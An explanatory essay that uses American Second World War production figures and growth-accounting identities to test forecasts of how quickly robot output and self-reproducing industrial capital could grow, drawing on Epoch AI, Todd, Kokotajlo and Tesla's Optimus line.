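# Wartime Production Surges and the Doubling Time of Productive Capital

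## What it means for output to surge and for capital to double

A wartime production surge is a rapid rise in the yearly output of weapons and other military goods. The best-known case is American production in the Second World War. The historian Christopher Tassava reproduces an index of American munitions output that rises from 100 in 1939 to 3,803 in 1943, a 38-fold increase in which output doubled about every nine months on average. The economy as a whole grew much more slowly. Between 1939 and 1944, the inflation-adjusted gross national product of the United States rose by about half, from $88.6 billion to $135 billion.

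The doubling time of productive capital, by contrast, is how long an economy takes to double its stock of the machines, buildings, power plants, vehicles and other equipment that people use to produce goods. In peacetime this usually takes decades. Some forecasters use wartime surges in output as a guide to how fast robots, or machines that build copies of themselves, could multiply. Whether the surges are a good guide depends on how the country produced the extra weapons. It can build more bombers by adding factories or by converting existing ones that made cars. Each car factory can be converted only once, while the total number of factories can keep growing for as long as people keep investing.

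### Flows and stocks

An output surge is a rapid rise in the yearly production of one class of goods, such as aircraft. Yearly production is a flow, a quantity per unit of time, while the number of machine tools in the aircraft plants on a given day is a stock. Output can surge without much change in the stock of capital used to produce it.

The stock of finished products is a third quantity, easily confused with output and capital. Suppose a plant makes 100 aircraft a month for two years and delivers them to an air force that began with 300. If the air force loses none, its fleet grows ninefold, to 2,700, while the plant's yearly output and its stock of machine tools stay the same. A statement that a country "doubled its aircraft" could refer to any of these three quantities, so a doubling time means little unless we know which one doubled.

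The confusion is harder to avoid with robots, because a robot is both a product and a piece of capital. In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) define a robot doubling time as the time it takes the number of robots in the world to double, and they put the most recent doubling at six years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that yearly production has doubled about every three years on average. These figures can both be right, because when production speeds up, it grows faster than the stock, which still consists largely of older units. The two works also may not count the same machines. Neither figure measures how fast the number of factories that make robots is growing.

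### An identity for weapons output

A single line of arithmetic is enough to sort the causes of a surge:

M = a × h × s × K

In the equation M = K × s × h × a, M is the value of the weapons that an economy makes in a year, at constant prices. K is the value of its productive capital, s is the share of that capital that works on weapons, h is the number of hours in the year that this capital runs, and a is the value of weapons that each dollar of running capital yields in an hour. The equation is true by definition, because a is output divided by the other three terms. It therefore can't be used to predict output, but it can split any rise in weapons output into changes in capital, share, hours and hourly output per dollar of running capital. Because the terms multiply, moderate changes in several of them together produce a large change in M.

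K is a crude measure because it counts a dollar's worth of bakery ovens the same as a dollar's worth of lathes, though only the lathes are of much use to a gunmaker. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) value the country's fixed assets at $95.7 trillion at the end of 2025, but $76.7 trillion of that was structures, including houses, and only $11.3 trillion was equipment. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes figures by type of capital, and BEA (2026) recommends its accounts to analysts judging how far an industry could surge and how readily capital can move between sectors.

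An army can also receive more than its country makes, because deliveries equal M plus goods taken from stock plus imports. Stocks run out. Depots that hold three million old shells can supply a million a year for three years. Imports last as long as the supplier is willing and able to provide them. Under Lend-Lease, the programme through which the United States supplied its allies, Tassava counts $13.8 billion of goods for Britain and $9.5 billion for the Soviet Union. The weapons among these goods added to what British and Soviet forces received, but not to British or Soviet M.

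Labour has no separate term in the identity, but it affects output through h and a. A second shift needs a second crew, and if managers cannot find one, the machines stand idle at night. If a shift has too few people, or they are too inexperienced, each machine-hour yields less. Learning raises a, because workers and engineers get more of a product from the same equipment as they gain practice with it. Tassava quotes the historian David Kennedy's judgement that American wartime innovation lay chiefly in plant layout, production organisation, economies of scale and process engineering, and most of that innovation raised a. Conversion can lower a for a time, when machines and people suited to one product begin making another.

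### Ceilings on share and hours

The share s cannot exceed 100 percent. A country that starts with 2 percent of its capital in weapons production could therefore raise weapons output at most 50-fold by reassigning capital, and in practice much less, because some capital must keep producing food for people and steel and electricity for the weapons plants. A country that already has 40 percent of its capital in weapons production could raise output at most 2.5-fold.

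A plant's running hours are limited too. A week has 168 hours, so a plant that works a single 40-hour shift could run at most 4.2 times as long. Utilisation is the usual term for how many hours a week, and how fully, people run the equipment they have. American agencies measure it in more than one way. The Federal Reserve defines capacity as the greatest output a plant can maintain on a realistic work schedule. FRED's *Capacity Utilization*, an online data series, puts manufacturing at 75.8 percent of that capacity in the second quarter of 2026. By that definition, factories could have produced about a third more.

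The U.S. Census Bureau's *Survey of Plant Capacity* for 2005 asked manufacturers for their full production under normal operating conditions and for the greatest output they could expect to sustain for a year or more in a national emergency. In the last quarter of that year, American factories ran at 71 percent of their full level and 53 percent of their emergency level. Running at the emergency level would have multiplied their output by 1.9. The possible increase varied widely by industry. Furniture plants, at 42 percent of their emergency level, could have made 2.4 times as much, while makers of petroleum and coal products, at 73 percent, could have added little more than a third. The bureau still collects both figures, along with plant hours per week, and its *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)* lists the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's supply arm,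 among the sponsors.

These are manufacturers' own estimates, made one plant at a time, and they probably overstate what all plants could produce together. Braun, Decker and Kamal (2025), in *Can Tariffs Spur Higher Factory Floor Utilization?*, point out that measures of capacity assume a full supply of inputs. The plants in a country cannot all hire the same spare workers. The three economists also illustrate how modest peacetime gains are. If American car plants returned from their 2024 utilisation to their 1990s average, they would make about 1.7 million more vehicles a year, a rise of a little over 15 percent. They add that growth through new plants is also possible, but with a longer lag. This construction lag, the delay between committing resources to new capital and getting output from it, is one reason a surge usually begins with existing plants.

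A rise in s or h lifts weapons output to a higher level, where it stays. During the climb, output may double every few months for several years and look just like exponential growth. One needs to know s and h to tell how close output is to the ceiling, because the shape of the curve doesn't show it.

### How capital compounds

K is different because capital helps to make more capital. In a year an economy produces output worth Y and invests a share i of it in new machines and buildings. Meanwhile a fraction d of the existing capital wears out or becomes obsolete, which economists call depreciation. The stock therefore changes by i × Y − d × K, and dividing by K gives its growth rate:

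g = i × (Y/K) − d

Y/K is the output that a dollar of capital supports in a year. Its inverse is the capital-output ratio, the value of the capital stock divided by the value of what it produces in a year. Trevor Swan wrote the equation without the depreciation term in *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation* (1956). *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses it for an economy in which machines can do all the work. Output per unit of capital in that economy is, in their words, "how many machines a machine can build per year".

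Actual values for i are easy to find. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the United States put 17 percent of its gross domestic product into productive capital in 2024 and China 31 percent, and that much of the American share only replaced worn-out or obsolete assets. Y/K is harder to estimate. ITIF's American figures imply a gross domestic product of about $30 trillion, and the Federal Reserve's accounts show $91.5 trillion of fixed assets at the end of 2024, which gives a capital-output ratio of about 3, or a Y/K of about a third. Leaving out houses would raise Y/K. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, illustrates the equation with a Y/K of 0.5 but writes that he has no credible estimate for an automated capital stock with all its robots, mines and power systems.

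The equation holds in every year, but it gives a steady growth rate only if Y/K stays constant. Machines need operators, so if capital grows and the workforce does not, each new machine adds less output than the one before. In a common textbook model, where owners of capital receive a third of all income, doubling capital with the same workers and technology raises output by only 26 percent, so a Y/K of 0.5 drops to about 0.31. If 20 percent of output is invested and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, growth in that model stops once capital reaches 2.8 times its starting level, because Y/K has then fallen to 0.25 and all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital.

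*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains present habits in the same way. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and more factories would be of little use to them with nobody to staff them. Boianovsky recounts that Evsey Domar, whose name is attached to early growth equations of this type, thought the extra capital an economy uses per unit of extra output was more likely a passive result of saving and technical progress than a cause of growth. Applying today's Y/K to an economy without workers is therefore an assumption, though perhaps a reasonable one.

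### A worked example

Suppose an economy's annual output is half its capital stock (Y/K = 0.5), it invests 20 percent of that output, and 5 percent of its capital depreciates each year. Its capital grows by 0.20 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.05, or 5 percent a year, and doubles in about 14 years. During a three-year war, it raises the share of its capital used to make weapons from 2 to 40 percent, runs that capital for 50 percent more hours, and keeps investing as before. Output per hour stays the same.

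| Term | Start | After three years | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capital on weapons, s | 2% | 40% | 20 |
| Hours, h (start = 100) | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Productive capital, K (start = 100) | 100 | 116 | 1.16 |
| Output per unit of capital per hour, a (start = 100) | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Weapons output, M (start = 100) | 100 | about 3,500 | about 35 |

Weapons output rises about 35-fold, doubling every seven months. New capital accounts for only 4 percent of the rise, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Reassignment accounts for 84 percent and longer hours for 11 percent.

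Only the change in share comes from history. Tassava puts war-related production at 2 percent of American gross national product at the start and 40 percent in 1943, a rise that took about four years. The other numbers are round, and share of output is only a rough stand-in for share of capital, but the result is of the same order as the 38-fold rise in the munitions index. In the example, the share of capital serving civilian needs also falls from 78 percent to about 40 percent, because 40 percent is making weapons and roughly another 20 percent is replacing and adding capital.

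Suppose instead that this economy made no weapons, that nobody consumed anything, and that workers never ran short. All output would go into new capital, which would grow by 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, or 45 percent a year, and double in about 1.9 years. (The sum adds new capital once a year. If it went to work at once, the answer would be 1.5 years. A construction lag pushes the other way.)

The imaginary economy therefore has three correct doubling times of seven months, 14 years and 1.9 years. The seven-month figure is useful for estimating how soon a country with plenty of civilian industry can supply far more shells. That pace cannot continue for long, because the weapons share would reach 100 percent eleven months after the end of the three years. The 14-year figure is how long capital takes to double while people consume most of what they make. The 1.9-year figure is the shortest doubling time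 the production methods allow, and it is the relevant one for machines that copy themselves. It corresponds to a one-sector version of the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its net output.

The limit is quite sensitive to its inputs. If Y/K is a third instead of 0.5, full reinvestment doubles capital in 2.8 years, and the ordinary peacetime doubling takes 42 years. Reinvesting less than all output matters as much. Latham-Proença cites a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh with a Y/K of 0.5, an invested share of 56 percent and depreciation of 10 percent, in which the economy grows by 18 percent a year and so doubles in a little over four years. No plausible choice of these numbers would double capital in seven months, which would take growth of about 230 percent a year and therefore a Y/K well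 above 2.

### Four ways for an industry to grow

An industry can increase its output by converting existing capacity from other uses, working longer hours, building new plant with inputs from outside the industry, or using its own output to expand its capacity. Real surges combine these methods, and each leaves different evidence.

Converted capacity is existing plant, labour or materials that move from one product to another. The standard example is the American carmakers, which by Tassava's account went over fully to war production only in 1942. Governments plan for conversion, and a rule in the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, calls for keeping the facilities, machine tools and skilled workers for wartime needs in a state that allows their "immediate use or conversion" in an emergency. Longer hours are simpler still, since the same people or new crews run the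 same machines for more of the week. Both sources draw on a finite reserve. The number of unemployed Americans fell from 8.1 million in 1940 to 670,000 in 1944, so there were few job seekers left to hire.

New plant can be mistaken for capital multiplying itself, even when it was built with outside inputs. These are the machines, materials, labour or parts that a growing industry receives from the rest of the economy or from abroad. The new shipyards that the United States Maritime Commission paid for on the Gulf and Pacific coasts added to the country's capital. But shipyards make ships, so the steel plate, cranes and welding sets needed for another yard had to come from other industries.

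Even if the economy in the example converts no existing factories, outside inputs can make its weapons industry grow quickly. Each year the economy builds new capital worth 10 percent of its existing stock, and for three years all of that new capital goes to the weapons industry. The industry's capital then grows about 16-fold, doubling every nine months, while the country's total capital still grows by 5 percent a year. An observer who visited only weapons plants might conclude that factories can reproduce themselves in nine months, but the weapons industry has built none of its own equipment. Its share of the country's capital has risen from 2 to 27 percent, and that share has the same ceiling as it would under conversion, though it approaches it more slowly.

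Self-reproduction is growth in which a productive system makes all the capital it adds, including the machines that make its machines. The usual measure of how close a system comes to this is closure, the share of its parts and inputs that it makes itself. Even a system with high closure can be limited by the inputs it buys. For example, a robot industry might make 95 percent of its inputs by value and buy the rest, such as chips and bearings, from suppliers who can deliver at most $1 billion worth a year. It could then add at most $20 billion of capital a year, however many robots it had. Its growth may be exponential at first, but once it reaches that limit it adds the same amount each year, and its doubling time keeps getting longer. Binder's calculation for an automated economy avoids this limit by assuming full closure, with no human labour and nothing bought from outside.

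Even rapid construction of new plants is not, by itself, evidence that capital is reproducing itself. One also has to know who made the plants' machine tools, and whether those toolmakers were expanding with equipment they had made themselves or with equipment the rest of the economy had built up over many years.

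## Robot forecasts that use the wartime comparison

Forecasters who compare robots with wartime weapons usually focus on the car industry. Car plants already assemble steel, motors, batteries and electronics into tens of millions of complicated machines a year, and in the Second World War such plants switched to making tanks and aircraft. Forecasters argue that if robots could do most physical work, companies and governments would want them as badly as wartime governments wanted bombers. Carmakers would then switch to making robots, which would help build more factories. The switch itself would be conversion of existing industry, and only what the robots built afterwards could count as self-reproduction. Some forecasts separate the two more clearly than others.

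### A billion robots a year

The researcher Carl Shulman gave an early version of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He compared makers of industrial robots, which produce hundreds of thousands of machines a year and take in tens of billions of dollars, with carmakers, which produce more than 60 million cars and take in over $2 trillion. He noted that American industry converted within several years during the war, without superhuman managers to help. If converted car plants produced the same total weight of machines as they do now, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year. Shulman estimates the doubling time separately, using costs rather than the wartime record. He thinks a set of robots, computers and factories would take less than a year to produce another such set, falling to months.

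In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Benjamin Todd estimates how many robots the world could build if car production were converted to making them. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. At 80 kg per robot, that weight would make 1.7 billion robots a year. Todd assumes the conversion would be 50 percent efficient, which leaves about 840 million, and he rounds this to a billion. He thinks the world could reach that rate in perhaps under five years.

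The calculation by weight estimates how many robots could be made but not when, so Todd bases the timing on the war, when car companies switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years". He starts from about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, so reaching a billion a year within five years would require output to grow tenfold annually, doubling every 3.6 months. He also considers slower growth without the car plants. Output would take 17 years to reach a billion a year if it doubled annually, and 44 years if it grew by 30 percent a year, a rate that many large companies have sustained and that Todd treats as a lower bound.

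Conversion would end at roughly a billion robots a year, because by then every car plant would be making robots. Todd assumes in his cost estimates that a robot lasts three years, so at a constant billion a year the world's stock of robots would stop growing at three billion. Further growth would require new factories, which he says could take significantly longer, though he expects robots to help build them and advanced AI to manage the work.

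### Tenfold growth for five years

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, replied to Todd with a growth rate from the war itself. After a quick look at the data, he judged that combat aircraft output had risen tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. He suggested that robot output might therefore grow tenfold a year for a couple of years, and so go from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years.

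His own description of the war leads to a much smaller number. If the tenfold rise takes a year and a half, the middle of his range, output reaches 100,000 and then doubles yearly for the remaining three and a half years, an 11.3-fold increase to about 1.1 million robots a year. If the tenfold rise takes one year, the result is 1.6 million, and if it takes two, 800,000. Even growing tenfold in each of the first two years and then doubling yearly for three would give only 8 million. Todd replied that tenfold growth for five years sounded like a lot, and that wartime producers had not quite managed it.

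Kokotajlo's description implies that output would pass a billion after about 15 years. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* has a similar view, expecting 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable robots. The participant points to how slowly Waymo's driverless taxis have spread even though the technology works.

Kokotajlo called his numbers wild guesses and meant them for a world run by humans. He expects things to go much faster under superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best people at every mental task. He argues that if superintelligence directs the work at every level, human wartime rates adjusted upward, perhaps fivefold, give a lower bound on the speed. He explained the factor of five in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The best industrialists build factories much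 faster than ordinary managers, which he said suggests that people are nowhere near a natural limit. He reasoned that if Elon Musk can build them twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be able to build them at least twice as fast as Musk.

The speed adjustment doesn't correct an error in the starting figure. Kokotajlo guessed that superintelligence would bring output to a billion robots within about a year, which is five years divided by a speedup of five. If the starting figure were fifteen years, the same speedup would give three years.

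Whether the adjusted rate is a true lower bound depends on what limits the pace. Better managers would waste less time on planning, design and mistakes, so they should convert existing plants faster than wartime managers did. Once those plants are full, growth depends on how fast new ones can be built, and wartime conversion rates are little guide to that. However, a surge in robots could last longer because robot production starts from a much smaller share of industry. Sixteen thousand humanoids at Todd's price of $100,000 each come to $1.6 billion, less than a thousandth of carmakers' revenue. Conversion could therefore multiply robot output by far more than 50, the limit for an economy that starts with 2 percent of its capital in weapons.

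### A million robots a month

Kokotajlo used the comparison again in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. During 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive red tape. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs to AI build factories there under its instruction. Converted factories make robots, which help build better factories that make more robots. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

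That is 12 million a year, about an eightieth of Kokotajlo's guess for the same interval in his reply to Todd. When 80,000 Hours asked how much lobbying, regulation and slow adoption would hold things back, he answered "Enormously", and said this was why the change took a whole year in the scenario.

The scenario separates conversion from self-reproduction. It gives the zones a doubling time of about a year if they were truly autonomous, and a shorter one because they can trade with the existing human economy. That trade brings in outside inputs, so the shorter figure reflects how fast the zones can draw on everyone else's capital as well as their own.

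One argument offered for the one-year figure is that car factories produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weak evidence because car factories make cars, not factories. The comparison also leaves out the plants that make the steel, glass and parts for those cars. If those plants weigh four times as much as the car factory, the whole chain needs five times as long to produce its own weight.

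### Growth before and after a demand shock

Epoch AI, a research group, used wartime rates more carefully in April 2026. For six products, it compared how much yearly output multiplied before and after a sudden rise in demand. The doubling times and the ratios in the last column are calculated from its figures.

| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Output doubling time before | Output doubling time after | After ÷ before |
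|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 37 months | 8 months | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 9 months | 5.6 months | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 30 months | 13 months | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | no growth | 5.4 months | 4.65 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 80 months | 30 months | 1.2 |
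| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | no growth | 16 months | 1.7 |

No wartime case comes near tenfold growth a year. Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but it started from almost nothing and still took four years to become an industry. Robot output would grow from 10,000 to 22 million in five years at the rubber rate, or to 1.7 million at the fighter rate.

Estimates of how fast drone production grew during the Ukraine war depend heavily on the starting level. Kokotajlo cites Ukraine's rise to several million drones a year from what he imagines was a few hundred, an increase of several orders of magnitude in a few years. Epoch AI counts global output of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and finds that annual growth rose only from 11 to 32 percent.

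Epoch AI concludes that demand shocks speed up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. It divides the yearly growth multiplier after the shock by the one before it. Soviet tanks give the low end and American fighters the high end, while rubber and drones fall outside this range. Epoch AI then applies the range to current robot trends. Output of quadrupeds, four-legged robots used mainly for inspection and security, doubles every 10 months, or multiplies by 2.3 a year. Multiplying 2.3 by 1.4 and by 2.2 gives yearly growth of 3.2 to 5.1 times, or a doubling every five to seven months, compared with Epoch AI's own range of five to eight months.

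The doubling time for fighters fell from 37 months to 8, making it 4.6 times shorter, so the "2.2 times" figure measures a different kind of speed-up. If the doubling time for quadrupeds shortened by the same factor as for fighters, output would double about every two months. The historical record doesn't show which kind of speed-up should apply to another product, and Epoch AI's choice gives the more cautious result here. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether its cases are optimistic or pessimistic for robots. Demand for a machine that replaces manual labour could be greater than any demand in the table, but wartime governments could order whole industries to switch.

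### What factories and parts allow

Epoch AI also examined what a robot maker would need and what would run out first. It imagined a shock at the end of 2027 and estimated how many robots the world could be making per year by the end of 2030.

| Robot type | Output in 2025 | Output doubling time, 2022–2025 | Rate at end of 2030, from past demand shocks | Rate at end of 2030, from factories and parts |
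|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 15–60 million | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as a central estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 150–600 million | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 150–600 million | no estimate |
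| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no estimate | no estimate |

Humanoid robot output is already doubling about as fast as American tank output did during the war. Epoch AI gives little weight to this pace because output is tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Its scenario assumes that, before the shock, the doubling time lengthens to about nine months.

For humanoids and quadrupeds, the estimates based on factories and parts are well below those based on past shocks, partly because factories take time to build. A new one takes 6 to 9 months in China at best and more than two years in most Western countries, so much of 2028 would pass before new capacity produced anything. Retooling an American car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's example is Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which it says switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.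 But Goodlede's *Kentucky factory that built gas cars for 70 years is now EV-only* (2026) reports that the conversion was still under way in August, four months after Epoch AI published, so 8 to 10 months was presumably the planned time. Ford spent $2 billion and removed 25,000 tons of equipment to switch from one kind of vehicle to another, so converting a plant can require a great deal of new capital even when the building and much of the workforce stay.

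Parts are the other limit on humanoid production. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and a humanoid of Epoch AI's basic design uses six planetary and four cycloidal. The supply of either type would limit output to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of it. Strain wave reducers, a compact third type for joints such as wrists and fingers, set the next-tightest limit, at 1 million. Limits for other scarce parts range from 1.25 million for torque sensors and high-resolution encoders to 4.5 million for servo motors. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful.

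Reducer makers can expand without building clean rooms. Epoch AI thinks a shock could raise their output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. More dexterous hands would offset some of that gain because they need more reducers. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers did the same, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

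All of these estimates assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers do the work. Epoch AI mostly sets aside robots that build robots, which it expects to matter only after companies have deployed large numbers of capable machines. Its ranges therefore cover converting existing factories and building new ones with outside inputs. They don't measure how fast robots could multiply on their own.

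### Weight or floor space

Epoch AI's figures suggest a much lower output than Todd's figure of a billion robots a year. RoboFab, the factory of the American humanoid maker Agility, covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Epoch AI assumes that its true capacity is 60 percent of the target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, so making 90 million cars a year takes about 900 million square feet. At RoboFab's rate, the same space could produce about 80 million humanoids a year, roughly a tenth of Todd's figure.

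The estimates differ because Todd converts cars to robots by weight, while Epoch AI's densities are based on floor space. Todd gets 9.4 robots per car. Epoch AI's densities give 0.9 robots in the floor space that yields one car, because a humanoid takes up about as much room on an assembly line as a car, despite weighing a nineteenth as much. Assembly depends on the number of parts to fit, align and test, and a robot with dozens of motorised joints has many of them in a small body. Weight is a better guide to materials, and the steel, aluminium and plastic that go into cars would be enough for far more robots than the assembly lines could put together. In the discussion of his estimate, Todd accepted that a further factor of two for this kind of difficulty would be reasonable.

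The three ceilings apply at different stages of production, and the lowest one sets the limit. Today's reducer makers could supply enough reducers for half a million humanoids a year, converted assembly plants could assemble about 80 million, and the materials in cars would make about 840 million.

The middle figure could be too high or too low. RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, and at that density all the car plants in the world would produce 2 to 6 million. But Tesla wants to make a million robots a year at its factory in Fremont, California, in space that had capacity for about 100,000 cars. That would be ten robots per car, slightly better than Todd's ratio.

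### Car lines that now make robots

Tesla's Fremont factory is the clearest current case of a car line converted to build robots. Tesla built its last Model S and Model X there on 9 May 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026), and gave their space to its Optimus robot. It kept the much larger Model 3 and Model Y lines, as stated in the City of Fremont's *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026).

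Citing the news outlet The Information, Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Tesla aims for a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and about 20,000 a week eventually. Five hundred a week would be 26,000 a year, less than 3 percent of the million a year Tesla intends to make.

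Output at Fremont thus rose about tenfold in roughly three months, doubling about once a month. It grew this fast because the company was starting up a line it had already paid for, with workers and engineers from its car programmes, and growth will slow as the line nears capacity. Wartime plants that had just converted were in the same position, so a growth rate measured in their first months would be just as misleading.

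The climb to full output is slow by comparison. In October, Musk told investors that Tesla had installed most of the line and would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach a million robots a year (Owens 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Tesla would then reach that rate at least 17 months after the last car. Musk's earlier dates have slipped. In January 2025 he forecast about 10,000 robots that year, and a year later he admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, according to Digital Today. In December 2026, he expected production at scale in the last quarter of 2027 but gave no number (Hale 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

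Lambert mostly describes problems with parts. The hands are fragile, components arrive misaligned, and suppliers can't maintain quality at volume. Tesla uses most of the finished robots for testing, training and data collection, and those in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. The production line is therefore adding very little to the capital that makes robots.

Other carmakers are bringing their methods to robots without necessarily giving up car lines. The Korean news report *車공장이 휴머노이드 훈련장으로…완성차업계 '피지컬 AI' 경쟁* (설, 2026) describes a new humanoid line at the Chinese carmaker Xpeng that uses the company's car-making methods and automates more than 80 percent of its key processes. Hyundai plans capacity for 30,000 robots a year in the United States. Both companies can apply what they know about mass production, quality control and managing suppliers. But a car's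 battery pack and drive motor don't fit into a humanoid, which needs actuators, reducers and torque sensors instead. A carmaker that converts its assembly line therefore still has to find or build a supply of joints.

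## Where American war production came from, 1939 to 1945

A converted factory can hire people and buy parts from the rest of the country, but a whole economy has to find them within its own borders or import them. National figures for the United States in the Second World War are therefore a better test of the claim that most wartime growth came from conversion. Redirecting output from civilian to military use explains almost nine-tenths of the rise in American military spending by one reasonable calculation, and about a fifth by another.

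### Output, labour and capital side by side

The munitions, military spending and gross domestic product (GDP) figures in this table are in 1943 prices and come from *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), which collects earlier estimates. The civilian employment and unemployment figures come from Tassava, and those for the armed forces and hours worked come from *The Macroeconomics of War and Peace* (Braun and McGrattan, 1993). The capital figures are Commerce Department estimates in 1958 prices.

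| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1944 ÷ 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions output ($ billion) | 2.8 | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 | 22 |
| Military spending ($ billion) | 3.0 | 14.4 | 51.7 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 31 |
| GDP ($ billion) | 135.4 | 155.2 | 173.2 | 190.7 | 205.6 | 1.52 |
| GDP minus military spending ($ billion) | 132.4 | 140.8 | 121.5 | 110.3 | 113.6 | 0.86 |
| Civilians employed (million) | 47.5 | 50.4 | 53.8 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 1.14 |
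| Unemployed (million) | 8.1 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| Armed forces (million) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 25 |
| Private hours worked per person over 16 (1941 = 100) | 93 | 100 | 107 | 109 | 106 | 1.14 |
| Privately owned business capital ($ billion) | 192.0 | 195.9 | 190.1 | 182.4 | 178.9 | 0.93 |
| Government-owned plant run by private firms ($ billion) | 0.8 | 5.9 | 21.0 | 36.7 | 44.8 | 56 |
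| Both kinds of capital ($ billion) | 192.8 | 201.8 | 211.1 | 219.1 | 223.7 | 1.16 |

Between 1940 and 1941, munitions output grew at a rate that would double it in seven and a half months. The doubling time was about six months between 1941 and 1942, 14 months between 1942 and 1943, and more than eight years between 1943 and 1944. Business capital grew by only 16 percent over the whole period.

The munitions series comes from the War Production Board, the agency that oversaw American war production from January 1942, and includes aircraft, ships, guns, ammunition and vehicles. The index that rose 38-fold covers a narrower class of goods, since Tassava lists aircraft and ships separately. That index fell by almost half in 1944, while the munitions series rose. Other estimates of war output rise 7- to 28-fold from 1940 to 1943, depending on what they include and how they price it. The lowest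 estimate also counts war construction and new war plants, which made up most of its total in 1940.

Industrial production as a whole grew much less. Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996) says it tripled between 1939 and 1944, while the War Production Board's final report, as summarised in Time's *Government Swan Song*, says only that it more than doubled in five years. The exact figure is uncertain because, by 1944, more than half of the Federal Reserve's production index was based on counts of hours worked, which officials marked up by assumed gains in productivity (Field 2025, *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*).

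GDP growth is uncertain too. The series in the table rises 32 percent between 1941 and 1944, but Braun and McGrattan report 52 percent for the same period. The gap presumably comes mostly from prices, because bombers have no ordinary market price. According to Field, wartime officials assumed that munitions prices were flat, while a price index the government developed decades later shows them falling, which makes real output grow faster. Prices of civilian goods are also doubtful because the government controlled them. Landon-Lane and Rockoff name the economist Robert Higgs as the most sceptical critic of using them. If official prices understate wartime inflation, civilians gave up more than the table shows.

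### New output and displaced output

Between 1940 and 1944, yearly military spending rose by $89 billion. GDP rose by $70 billion, and the output left for everyone else fell by $19 billion. Growth of the whole economy thus covered 79 percent of the military increase, and displaced civilian output covered 21 percent. (Military spending includes soldiers' pay and bases. Munitions made up about two-thirds of the increase.)

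The result depends on the starting year, because civilian output was also growing in 1940 and 1941 as the country recovered from the Depression. With 1941 as the starting year, displacement accounts for 35 percent of the military increase to 1944 and 46 percent of the increase to 1943, when civilian output was at its lowest.

The other calculation uses multiples. Military spending's share of GDP rose 20-fold, from 2.2 percent to 44.7 percent, while GDP grew by half. On a logarithmic scale, the change in share accounts for 88 percent of the rise in military spending and GDP growth for 12 percent. Both calculations describe the same events, in which the military took all of the added output plus some of what civilians had been getting. Military spending could grow 31-fold because it started from almost nothing. "Mostly redirection" is therefore a fair explanation of the growth rate, but it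 gives the wrong idea of where the resources came from. A country starting at full employment would have had to take far more from its civilians to get the same weapons.

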